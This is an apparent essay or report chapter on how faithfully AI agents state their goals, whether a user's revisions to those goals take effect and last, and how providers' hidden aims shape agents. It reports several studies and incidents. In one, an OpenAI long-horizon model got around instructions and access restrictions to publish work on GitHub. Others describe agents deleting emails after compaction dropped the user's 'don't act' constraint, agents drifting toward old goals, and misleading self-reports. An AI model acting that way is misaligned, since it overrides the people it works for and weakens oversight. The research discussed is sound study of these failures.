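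To measure empathy, the researchers had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer questions under instructions to be caring and again under instructions to be detached. They averaged the model's internal activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, b, in the space of possible activity. If a is the activity at the end of a participant's instructions, the empathy score is

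s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

which measures how far a extends in that direction. The researchers rescaled the scores and drew them as a wheel with longer wedges for stronger traits.

All participants first predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. About half then saw the wheel. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and could change the instructions.

Predictions differed significantly from the measurements on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the measurements indicated, and less sycophantic and much less serious. But higher predictions went with higher measurements on every trait, so people had a sense of which instructions would produce more of a trait, even though they misjudged the level. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the measurement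 scale may have exaggerated the errors.

The measurements may also be off. When the researchers wrote instructions for five levels of each trait, the scores followed those levels closely for empathy and four other traits, less closely for sycophancy, and poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This check compared the scores with the levels specified in the instructions, not with how participants' chatbots behaved. A wheel computed from inside the model can therefore be unfaithful too, and must pass the same two tests as a sentence the model writes.

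After the chat, people who had seen the wheel trusted their chatbot more than those who hadn't, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues attribute the difference to the display, but the evidence for this is weak. The group with the wheel had already given somewhat higher ratings before seeing it, though not significantly so, and the change in trust from before to after didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437).

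The wheel did not appear to change what people made. People who had it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those without it, and the finished chatbots had similar trait scores. The wheel also did not make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, although they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy or too short for the display to matter. One participant did get a useful warning. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the wheel that the chatbot did not prioritize these, and then received false information from it.

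### People misreport their reasons too

People often can't say faithfully what drives their own behaviour, so it may seem unfair to demand this of an agent. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining their behaviour often draw on common ideas about why someone would act that way, without having observed what moved them.

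The stockings experiment is closely parallel to the work on language models, since it amounts to a swap test that people fail. This is a good reason to distrust explanations as evidence, whether they come from people or models, and to stop treating every unfaithful statement as a lie. But an unfaithful statement is no more useful for being common among people too. A traveller who reads "lowest total price" needs the agent to choose by total price, including the suitcase fee.

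People also have other grounds for trusting each other, such as a shared situation, a reputation to protect, and someone to hold responsible, and some of these are missing or weaker with an agent. But a tester can give an agent the same choice 40 times with one detail changed and no memory of the earlier rounds, which is hardly possible with a person. A designer can also make the goal an input, as in a planner, so nobody has to rely on introspection.

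*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Neither test of faithfulness requires this. A developer could write the label "lowest total price" for an agent that does choose that way, and the label would pass both tests. But it would stay the same if a later version of the agent chose differently, so users could not rely on it to remain accurate.

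### A goal as whatever predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that pursues that goal. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of protecting its queen, whatever its code looks like. On this view, there is no further fact inside the machine that a stated goal could match.

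Both tests still apply on Dennett's view, because they require only predictions. Even the name swap tests a prediction, namely that nothing will change. His view does remove the requirement that the stated goal correspond to a particular item inside the system, such as a planner's formula. Internal measurements then become one more way of predicting behaviour, and are no more decisive than the others about what the goal is. The goal of the agent whose choice changed in 12 of 40 pairs would be something like "a low price, with a preference for certain airlines", because that description predicts its choices better than "a low price" does.

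Two descriptions of an agent's goal can also predict its behaviour so far equally well. Which of the two fare goals the screen shows matters only to travellers who sometimes take luggage, so testers need to know which future cases the user cares about.

Sometimes no description of an agent's goal predicts its behaviour well. Many of the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested did not commit to a ranking of values, and some agents may have no stable way of trading price against comfort. Any single goal shown on the screen for such an agent would be wrong. A more accurate display would show that the agent has no settled preference between the cheap flight at six and the expensive one at noon, and prompt the traveller to choose.

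## Whether a user's revision takes effect and lasts

A traveller who finds that an agent has the wrong goal can give it a different one. The argument's third premise is that the revision takes effect and lasts. The agent's reply, "Understood, I've updated your goal," is not evidence of either, because it is only another statement by the agent about its goal.

A revision is effective if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

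1. Does the agent's behaviour change?
2. Does it change in the way the user asked?
3. Does the change persist through a long task, into subtasks that the agent hands to other agents, and into later sessions?

### A limit lowered from 200 to 150 dollars

Suppose a user asks an LLM agent to book one night in the best-reviewed hotel room it can find for at most 200 dollars. The agent reserves a 180-dollar room with free cancellation and keeps comparing hotels. The user then lowers the limit to 150 dollars.

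Suppose a user lowers an agent's limit for a room from 200 dollars to 150 halfway through a task, and the agent books one for 140. The revision may have worked, or the agent may have been about to choose that room anyway. To find out whether the revision takes effect, a tester needs a case where the two limits lead to different choices. The tester can then run the task several times with a limit of 200 throughout, several times with 150 throughout, and several times with the change halfway. If the revision takes effect, the bookings in the third set should look like those in the second.

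The agent's behaviour can also change in the wrong way. The agent might book a 145-dollar room with a 30-dollar cleaning fee, or give up the search. It might also book the 140-dollar room but fail to cancel the 180-dollar one. The new booking would be within the limit, but the user would owe 320 dollars.

The third question has three parts, and the revision can fail at each:

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
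|---|---|---|
| Long task | After hours of searching, the agent still applies the limit of 150 | The agent summarises its earlier work and leaves out the limit |
| Subtask | A second agent that searches for rooms also works to 150 | The first agent passes on the original request, with 200 |
| Later session | The agent applies 150, or asks whether it still holds | The agent finds an old note that gives the limit as 200 |

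A revision shouldn't always last. If a user lowered the spending limit for one trip only, an agent would be making a mistake by applying that limit to an anniversary trip a year later.

### Changing course in the middle of a task

Many agents have no good way to take in a new instruction while they work, a problem that *Revisable by Design* (2026) identifies but overstates. The paper argues that users of current agents submit a request and regain control only when the agent finishes or fails, but some products let users pause an agent or take over.

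Work that began under the old limit may also still be in progress when the new one arrives. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for servers that run LLM agents. Its system assigns a version to each stretch of work. When the user revises the task, the system first revokes the old version's permission to publish output or change the current state, then lets the new version reuse any finished work that is still valid. A payment that had already reached the hotel would still need to be cancelled separately.

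The best evidence on whether agents follow a revision comes from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map service. In one condition, a simulated user made a mistaken request, then corrected it about 60 per cent of the way through the task. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the corrected goal in 54 per cent of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 41 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Without the correction, the same models achieved that goal in 2 to 5 per cent of tasks.

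The correction therefore changed what the agents did, although they still failed in about half the tasks or more. Some of those failures may have been unrelated to the revision. Agents in the comparison runs never received the correct request, so those runs don't show how often agents would have succeeded if they had received it from the start.

An agent can acknowledge a revision without acting on it. In one failed run, the user asked whether walking or driving to a university was quicker, then added that the trip started from Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it answered for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent updated the form and recalculated the routes.

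Newer models may do better than these, but Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that even frontier reasoning models sometimes use an old value after the user has updated it. In the hotel example, both 200 and 150 remain in the conversation, and the agent has to pick the later one. When open-source models gave the old value, the researchers could still recover the new one from the models' internal activity, so the models had the right information but failed to select it.

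Guo and colleagues corrected most of these errors by directing the model's attention to the current value. This worked when the question asked for the value directly. An agent choosing a hotel has a harder task because it must apply the limit without being asked for it.

### Keeping what the old goal left behind

An agent can adopt a new goal for its next actions but leave the results of the old goal in place. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, observed this in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

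The researchers measured drift through action, meaning money that the agent failed to put into the right stocks, and drift through inaction, meaning old stocks that it failed to sell. The second score is

GD = ψ_e − ψ_b

Here ψ_e is the share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end, and ψ_b is the same share for an agent that had pursued low emissions all along. If the shares are 25 and 5 per cent, the score is 0.20. A negative result counts as zero.

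Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Across the four models, agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action, even though their instructions explicitly told them to sell the old stocks. A hotel agent that drifted in this way would keep new bookings under $150 but fail to cancel the $180 room it had already booked.

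Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the models drifted because they were imitating the pattern of their own earlier actions. The length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain most of the drift, since filler text of the same length caused much less. When asked at the end what their goal was, models that had drifted more were more likely to state a wrong one. In this setting, at least, asking the agent could have revealed the problem.

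Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models. Over 30 rounds, all except GPT-4o mini resisted emails and news stories that argued against their goal. The models had more trouble when the goal changed. In the test closest to a user's revision, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, but the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

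This was a hard test because the researchers edited the original instructions without telling the agent. Its history of pursuing profit no longer matched its instructions, and it was also receiving messages in the simulation that encouraged it to pursue profit. A user who writes "I've changed my mind" gives a much clearer signal. But the test is a fair model of a goal panel that rewrites the agent's instructions when the user edits a goal. Such a panel should also add a message to the conversation stating the old and new goals.

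### When the agent summarises its own work

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task has nearly filled the window, many agents summarize the work so far, discard the original text and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. A limit that the user set earlier then remains in effect only if the summary includes it.

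Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message that did not authorise deletion, such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted it. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, a large improvement that still left users' emails at risk.

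Wang and colleagues call such instructions side constraints, because removing them leaves the main task intact but changes which actions are acceptable. In broader tests, the compaction methods kept 17 per cent of these constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the kind of conversation, and methods that didn't use a large language model kept none. Some methods kept about 90 per cent when the conversation was a tenth as long.

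More capable agents also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out one rule, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel within a spending limit, the limit is the kind of instruction that was dropped more often.

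According to the researchers, this happens because an agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, but the user's rules often exist only in the conversation. Losing them may not affect the quality of the work. Among the models that compacted often enough to test, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores for the two with the largest context windows. A user who judged the agent by its results would therefore have little reason to suspect that it had lost a rule.

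One remedy is to store the user's constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts these constraints and attaches them to each new summary. It preserved over 90 per cent of them, and the models then complied in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions. This supports the proposal by Molinaro and colleagues for a lasting record of goals, since a constraint in such a record would remain available even if the agent left it out of its summary.

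### Other agents and later sessions

Handing work to another agent creates a similar gap. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for checking mathematics in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to sub-agents, which can't see its conversation and work only from the instructions and files they receive. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that such delegation depends on the coordinator describing the task correctly in ordinary language. If the coordinator sends out a hotel search with a limit of 200 dollars and the user then changes the limit, the sub-agent will keep using the old limit until the coordinator sends the new one.

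Information can also get lost when a sub-agent reports back to the coordinator. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a sub-agent couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Similarly, a sub-agent that found no room under 150 dollars might return one for 170 without explaining why. These works show how a revision could get lost between agents, but not how often that happens.

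Passing on the whole history isn't safe either. When Menon and colleagues had newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, many of them continued its drift. Some put new money into the right stocks but kept the existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a second simulation, where agents sorted a queue of hospital patients, most models recovered, so the risk depends heavily on the task.

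An agent relies on stored notes about the user in later sessions. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated note, such as the airline the user used to fly, even when the current conversation contains the right answer. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a user's circumstances had changed. Models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it. They also struggled to recognise that one change can make related memories invalid. For example, a user who lowers the hotel limit after losing a job probably no longer wants the expensive restaurant the agent has on file.

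An agent can remember a revision without acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) compares whether agents can recall a preference with whether they act on it unprompted. One agent stored a user's peanut allergy and later recommended pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even the best systems acted on no more than two thirds of the preferences they could recall, and did worst on those related to health and therapy. A user who asks for their hotel limit and is told "150 dollars" therefore can't be sure that the agent will apply that limit to the next booking.

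### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In all these experiments, the agent loses or neglects an instruction, but an agent may also overstep an instruction it still has in order to pursue its goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports failures of this kind during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had not detected them. According to IT Brief, the model had found a way to improve results on a public benchmark for training language models and was instructed to report them only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the benchmark's public instructions and submitted the work publicly on GitHub, despite restrictions meant to prevent outside access.

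The two sets of instructions conflicted, and the model followed the set its user had ruled out. OpenAI observed that earlier systems tended to stop when they met such restrictions, while this one kept trying. Persistence is useful in a model that works for hours on a hard problem, but also gives it more opportunities to do something the user has forbidden. OpenAI suspended access, developed new tests and monitoring, and gave users more visibility and control before allowing limited use again.

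The model got around both the instruction to report only in Slack and the restrictions on outside access. A limit that a user revises partway through a task has to hold up against the same persistence, and also against the agent's tendency to continue what it was already doing.

### Feeling in control

Users may not notice that a revision has failed, because having a control can be satisfying in itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. People were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. They also made better forecasts because they used the algorithm more.

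Those adjustments worked, but Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found a similar effect even when the settings didn't work. People were more satisfied with a social media feed that had controls, whether or not they worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

Outside the laboratory, even researchers can find it hard to establish whether a control works. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from more than 22,000 volunteers to test YouTube's feedback buttons. It compared people whose clicks reached YouTube with people whose clicks did not. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent. But Liu, Wu and Resnick found in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024) that "Not interested" removed an average of 88 per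 cent of unwanted recommendations from the home page.

Mozilla's audit counted how many of the recommendations real users received resembled a video they had rejected. Liu and colleagues instead used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic, then clicked the button repeatedly to remove that topic from their recommendations. The button may therefore work for a persistent user who wants to remove one topic but do little for an ordinary user who clicks it occasionally. Even for the automated accounts, it had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

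One small study, *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), tested how people react when an agent ignores or opposes their strategy. Eighteen people played the board game Risk by describing a strategy in words, which the system turned into moves. In one mode the system followed the player's strategy, in another it ignored the strategy and tried to win, and in a third it deliberately worked against the strategy.

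Players gave significantly higher ratings for alignment, transparency, usability and trust when the system followed their strategy. But their ratings did not differ significantly between a system that ignored their strategy and one that opposed it, and the opposing system scored slightly higher on all four measures.

The study had only 18 participants (average age about 22), so it could easily have missed a real difference between those two modes. The reported tests also appear to treat each player's three ratings as coming from different people, which doesn't fit the design. The researchers collected ratings but didn't ask players to identify what the system was doing. The results still suggest that a low rating may not reveal whether an agent is careless about the user's goal or is pursuing the opposite one.

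People are probably more likely to notice a failed revision when its result is easy to see. The older adults who tried the BRIDGE robot, for example, often didn't notice when it ignored their requests for a change in force. Users might also not notice that a hotel search had left out the quieter rooms they asked for, though a 180-dollar charge would stand out on a bank statement.

### When an imperfect control is better than none

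A control that works most of the time is better than no control if the user keeps checking the agent's proposals, but it can be worse if the user stops. Suppose an agent without a spending limit would propose 100 bookings above 150 dollars, and a user who checks them all would miss 10. A 150-dollar limit that works 80 per cent of the time would leave 20 for the user to catch. A user who checks these as carefully as before would miss 2, but one who trusts the limit and stops checking would let all 20 through, twice as many as without the limit.

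More generally, let f be the share of bad actions that the control lets through, m the share the user overlooks without the control, and m′ the share the user overlooks with it. The control reduces the number of bad actions if

f × m′ < m

In the example, f is 0.2 and m is 0.1, so the limit helps as long as the user still catches more than half of what it lets through. We can't assume users will, because practitioners admitted to Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful about permission requests. The worst case is an ineffective control that makes users feel secure, because f is then 1 and any loss of attention makes matters worse.

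Reminders are an imperfect control, but worth having. Repeating the instruction in the inbox experiment more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly found that drift in long conversations levelled off, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level it reached. A reminder takes little effort and can help even if the user remains suspicious, but it is a poor substitute for checking when a single mistake is expensive or irreversible.

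A payment service can enforce a spending limit without relying on the agent's memory. If the service refuses any charge above 150 dollars, the limit holds even when the agent, its summary and its sub-agents have all lost it. But the service has to receive the new limit whenever the user changes it, and it can't find a better room or cancel the old reservation. It also can't enforce a revision such as "I'd rather be well rested than save money", which has no single number to check.

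For revisions like that, the agent can make its response easier to check by reporting what it has done differently. Instead of "I've updated your goal," it could say "I've cancelled the room by the station and am now looking only at quiet streets," which the user can check with the hotel and in the next list of results.

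## Goals of the provider that the agent does not mention

An agent can accept a user's revision, apply it from then on, and still serve a goal the user never hears about. The argument's fourth premise is that the display leaves out no goal that matters to the user, and this can be false even if everything the agent says is true.

Suppose the Lisbon assistant does pursue the lowest total price, including the suitcase, and the screen shows this goal. It books the 120-euro flight. A third airline flies the same route for 110 euros with a suitcase included, but it pays the provider no commission, so the provider has left its fares out of the search. The stated goal passes both tests of faithfulness, because it predicts which of the flights in the search the assistant will book, and swapping the airlines' names does not change which one it books. The user still pays ten euros more because the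 provider excluded the cheaper fare before the search began.

### A shortest path past the advertisements

*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) describes a similar case with a robot and some boxes. The robot has to reach a flag safely in as few actions as possible, counting each one-square move and each 90-degree turn as an action. A human operator chooses among three routes, and the robot recommends one that passes several advertisements.

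This recommendation is right given the robot's goal, because the robot is too wide for the gap on the middle route and the other open route would require extra turns. But the designer of the robot and its surroundings wanted the operator to see the advertisements. So the designer narrowed the gap with boxes and started the robot facing left, which made the route past the advertisements the shortest available.

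An operator who inspected the robot's goal, plan and reasoning would find only the flag, the number of actions and the width of the gap, and nothing about advertisements. Caglar and colleagues argue that an explanation of the robot alone can mislead as misdirection does, by drawing attention to the wrong actor, even if nobody intends this. Their more familiar example is a recommender system, whose stated aim is to suggest products the user will like, while its designer wants the user to spend more.

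### Explaining the layout as well as the route

Their solution is an explanation in two parts. The first part shows why the robot's plan is the best one as things stand, using model reconciliation, which supplies facts the user lacks until the plan makes sense. The second part shows how the designer's choices led every best plan to serve the designer. A valid explanation meets four conditions:

1. It corrects the user's picture of the robot only with true facts, and its "what if" part changes only things the designer could control.
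2. Once the user knows the facts about the robot, the recommended plan is the best available.
3. Once the user also knows the relevant facts about the design, every best plan achieves the designer's goal, and the recommended plan is still one of them.
4. If the designer had chosen differently in some respect, at least one best plan would not have achieved the designer's goal.

In the example, the first condition excludes from the explanation any changes the designer couldn't make, such as moving the flag if its position was fixed. The second requires the operator to learn that the robot is wide and can only pass through wide spaces, which rules out the middle route. The third requires the operator to see that every remaining shortest plan passes the advertisements, which depends partly on the robot's starting direction. The fourth holds because the robot would have taken the middle route,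 which has no advertisements, if the designer hadn't placed the boxes.

Without the third condition, the robot might have chosen a route with advertisements by chance when an equally short one had none. Without the fourth, it might have passed advertisements because they were on the only road to the flag.

An explanation that meets all four conditions doesn't prove that anyone intended the result. Someone has to supply the method with a guess at the designer's goal. When Caglar and colleagues tested their program on 20 standard planning problems, they picked the "designer's goal" at random from the facts that the robot's best plan made true. The program found an explanation in every case, although no designer had wanted any of these things. Someone who wrongly suspected a travel company of favouring an airline could also get such an explanation, so they would need evidence of motive as well,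 such as a commission agreement.

The designer may want to hide its influence, so the researchers expect users to get such explanations from an independent tool. Speed need not be an obstacle, since the program took between 8 and 76 seconds on average per problem, although an ordinary explanation of the robot took less than half a second. Access to information is a harder problem, because the tool needs information about what the designer could have changed. In the flight example, perhaps only the provider knows that it removed an airline.

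### What people did when they knew the designer's aim

Caglar and colleagues also tested these explanations on 120 people recruited online, in three groups of 40. Each person helped six robots reach their flags. Every robot recommended the route past the advertisements, and participants could accept it or choose another. They then watched a video of the journey, and each advertisement made it about three seconds longer. Everyone received the same payment however long they took, so avoiding the advertisements slightly raised their hourly earnings.

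The first group received no explanations. The second learned why the robot recommended its route. The third also learned that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements, and how the boxes or the robot's build and starting position caused this.

| Measure | No explanation | Robot's reasons | Robot's reasons and designer's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
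| Average trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the route without advertisements, two routes | Between the other groups | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the route without advertisements, three routes | Between the other groups | 35% | 9.2% |
| Chose a route the robot couldn't pass, three routes | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |

People who knew that somebody had arranged the route to show them advertisements were much more likely to take it. They also reported more trust in the robot and in the person who had arranged the route.

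The evidence for the change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the change in trust. The third group trusted the designer significantly more than either of the other groups did. It also trusted the robot significantly more than the group given no explanation (p = 0.003), but only marginally more than the group given the robot's reasons alone (p = 0.07). These p-values are lower than the reported averages and spreads would normally give with 40 people per group, so the analysis probably counted each person's repeated ratings as independent. The differences in route choice are large enough to probably be significant even if each person were counted only once.

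Caglar and colleagues offer two reasons for the result. The advertisements inconvenienced participants too little to be worth avoiding, and participants who understood the designer's goal tried to help achieve it. One wrote that passing the advertisements was the designer's wish and "otherwise you might be failing the brief". Another didn't know whether the task was to avoid the advertisements or to see them. Participants' willingness to help the designer is a serious weakness in the experiment, because the designer was in effect the research team, which was paying them. Someone booking a flight has no such reason to help the provider earn its commission.

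The short time the advertisements took can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same in all three groups. When there were two routes, people in the second group avoided the advertisements in more than half of their choices, so some evidently minded losing a few seconds or found the advertisements annoying. The belief that they should serve the designer would explain the difference between the groups, but it doesn't directly explain why they trusted the designer more.

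Alternatively, the disclosure may have made people less suspicious. Participants who had only the robot's reasons were puzzled by the advertisements, and one complained that nothing explained why the robot preferred that route when the distance was the same. Their puzzlement may have led them to try the other route. Those who were told the designer's aim had an explanation and may have stopped looking for a problem. This would fit the earlier finding that even empty explanations can reassure people.

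Some of the added trust may also have been reasonable. Participants were asked how well they could predict the designer's choices, and people who knew the aim could predict them better. One participant called the designer's way of fitting in the advertisements "pretty smart", which praises competence more than motives. But participants also gave higher answers when asked directly how much they trusted the designer.

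A further experiment could separate these explanations by telling participants that they are free to avoid the advertisements and paying them more for finishing quickly. Caglar and colleagues suggest higher costs and rewards for speed. If people who knew the designer's aim then avoided the advertisements more often than the others, the small cost and unclear instructions would explain the original result. If they still followed the robot and trusted the designer more, disclosure would have made them less wary. A fourth group could read a statement with no real information, such as "The designer placed the boxes to meet the designer's goals", to show how much of the effect depends on what people learn.

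### When openness serves the provider

A provider may benefit from admitting its aims, at least if few customers leave as a result. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) distinguishes the people who receive an explanation from those who benefit from it. Weller lists eight kinds of transparency and considers six of them broadly good for society, such as explanations that help a developer find a fault or let someone challenge a credit decision. The other two mainly benefit the company that deploys the system. One makes users comfortable enough to keep using the system, and the other leads them to do something the company wants, such as buying a product.

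Weller says an explanation is faithful only if it conveys a true understanding without hiding important details. This is stricter than requiring the stated goal to match the operative one. Everything in the robot's explanation is true, but it fails Weller's test because it leaves out why the boxes are there.

A company that gives only faithful explanations can still choose the ones that suit it. The Lisbon assistant could justify the 120-euro flight by its price, baggage allowance or arrival time, and its provider could have it mention whichever makes users most likely to book. Mirsky and colleagues warn that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. They add that a language model can sound confident, warm and empathetic without having demonstrated any competence.

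Openness about goals also tells the provider more about the user. Weller suggests sharing private information only with a partner one already trusts, because information gives the other side power. A record of the user's goals might show that the user must be in Lisbon by Saturday morning and will pay to arrive rested. This helps the assistant choose a flight, but also helps a company that sells flights work out how much the user would pay. Users may therefore have to trust the provider before they can use a feature meant to give them grounds for trust.

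Economic theory suggests that requiring providers to disclose their interests may lead them to share less of other useful information. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2021) models a seller who knows more than the buyer about an object's value and about how much profit its sale would bring. The seller reveals information about value selectively, to steer the buyer towards more profitable objects. If a rule forces the seller to reveal the profit as well, steering no longer works, and the seller may then have no reason to reveal the object's value, or even to find it out.

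For example, a travel company might research baggage fees because it can use them to steer customers away from airlines that pay it no commission. If customers could see the commissions and allowed for them, the company might stop doing the research. Customers would then get advice that is less slanted, but also less information. Onuchic shows that transparency can have this effect, but not that it always does. The effect depends on whether the seller can commit to a disclosure policy in advance. A provider that earns money from user subscriptions would still have a reason to do the research.

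Users may also find it hard to notice a provider's influence. Jang and Sundar argue from communication theory that people who see an agent as carrying out their own goals are less likely to examine its actions or feel they need an explanation. A panel headed "Your goal" encourages users to see the agent this way. It accurately states what the user asked for, but it may draw attention away from the company that decided which options the agent could consider.

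*Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (Banovic, Yang and colleagues, 2023) claims that untrustworthy AI can deceive its users and gain their trust. If so, honest providers can't rely on users to distinguish them from dishonest ones, who can display the same signs of trustworthiness. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) urges designers to choose reliable cues and calls on the industry to regulate their use.

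Looking for problems doesn't necessarily protect users either. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair answers (*How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*). The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and overlooked subtler social biases. Many trusted the chatbot more afterwards, even when it had made a mistake. An airline missing from a list of fares would be even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

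### Hidden instructions, advertising and public records

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users don't normally see. These can include goals that users would want to know about, like the secret instruction that had GPT-4.1 book only American Airlines flights in the experiment described earlier.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts.

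Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders check it for hidden instructions, but it can't reveal everything that shapes an agent. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do so in its system prompt. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. Readers also have to trust the company that the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't use it to find objectives that exist only in the trained model.

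Advertising is a more ordinary reason for a provider to influence an agent. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some users in the United States. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Users can see and ignore a labelled advertisement beside an answer, which makes it easier to deal with than the robot's boxes.

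Sponsored options are harder to keep separate when an agent acts for the user. An assistant that lists five flights can mark the sponsored one, but an assistant that books a flight makes a single choice, and the user may see only the ticket. A tester could swap the airlines' names to reveal a preference for an advertiser, but this would miss an airline that the provider had removed before the search. The tester should therefore also compare the fares the assistant considered with those from an independent source, which could reveal omissions such as the missing 110-euro flight.

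Most users won't run such tests, so they depend on what companies publish and what outsiders check. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that a single user is seldom well placed to form trust in a particular developer. Public records could help, but they have large gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information on 45 items for each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank because the researchers found no public information.

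The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that developers publish agent-specific safety and evaluation documents for only four of the 30 agents. They disclose no internal safety results for 25 and no third-party testing data for 23. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

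Even a complete entry in the index would not settle whether an agent serves its provider's other goals, because the researchers recorded what companies had published and did not test how the agents behaved. The index's six categories cover subjects such as technical capabilities, user control and safety, but none is devoted to how a provider profits from an agent's choices. Nearly all the agents also rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so decisions by a company other than the agent's provider may also affect the user.

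Companies can also publish more instead of changing anything. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, discusses "transparency-washing", in which a company's talk of openness creates an illusion of progress. It also warns that companies can treat disclosure as a game and release information of little value. The 2025 edition, from Stanford CRFM, reports that companies engaged less with the index than before. Its researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

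### What European law requires of recommenders

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to explain how their recommender systems select or rank what users see. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text. In their terms and conditions, platforms must clearly explain the "main parameters" of these systems and any options users have to change or influence them. They must also explain why the system suggests certain information, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ranking options, it must let users switch between them easily in the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

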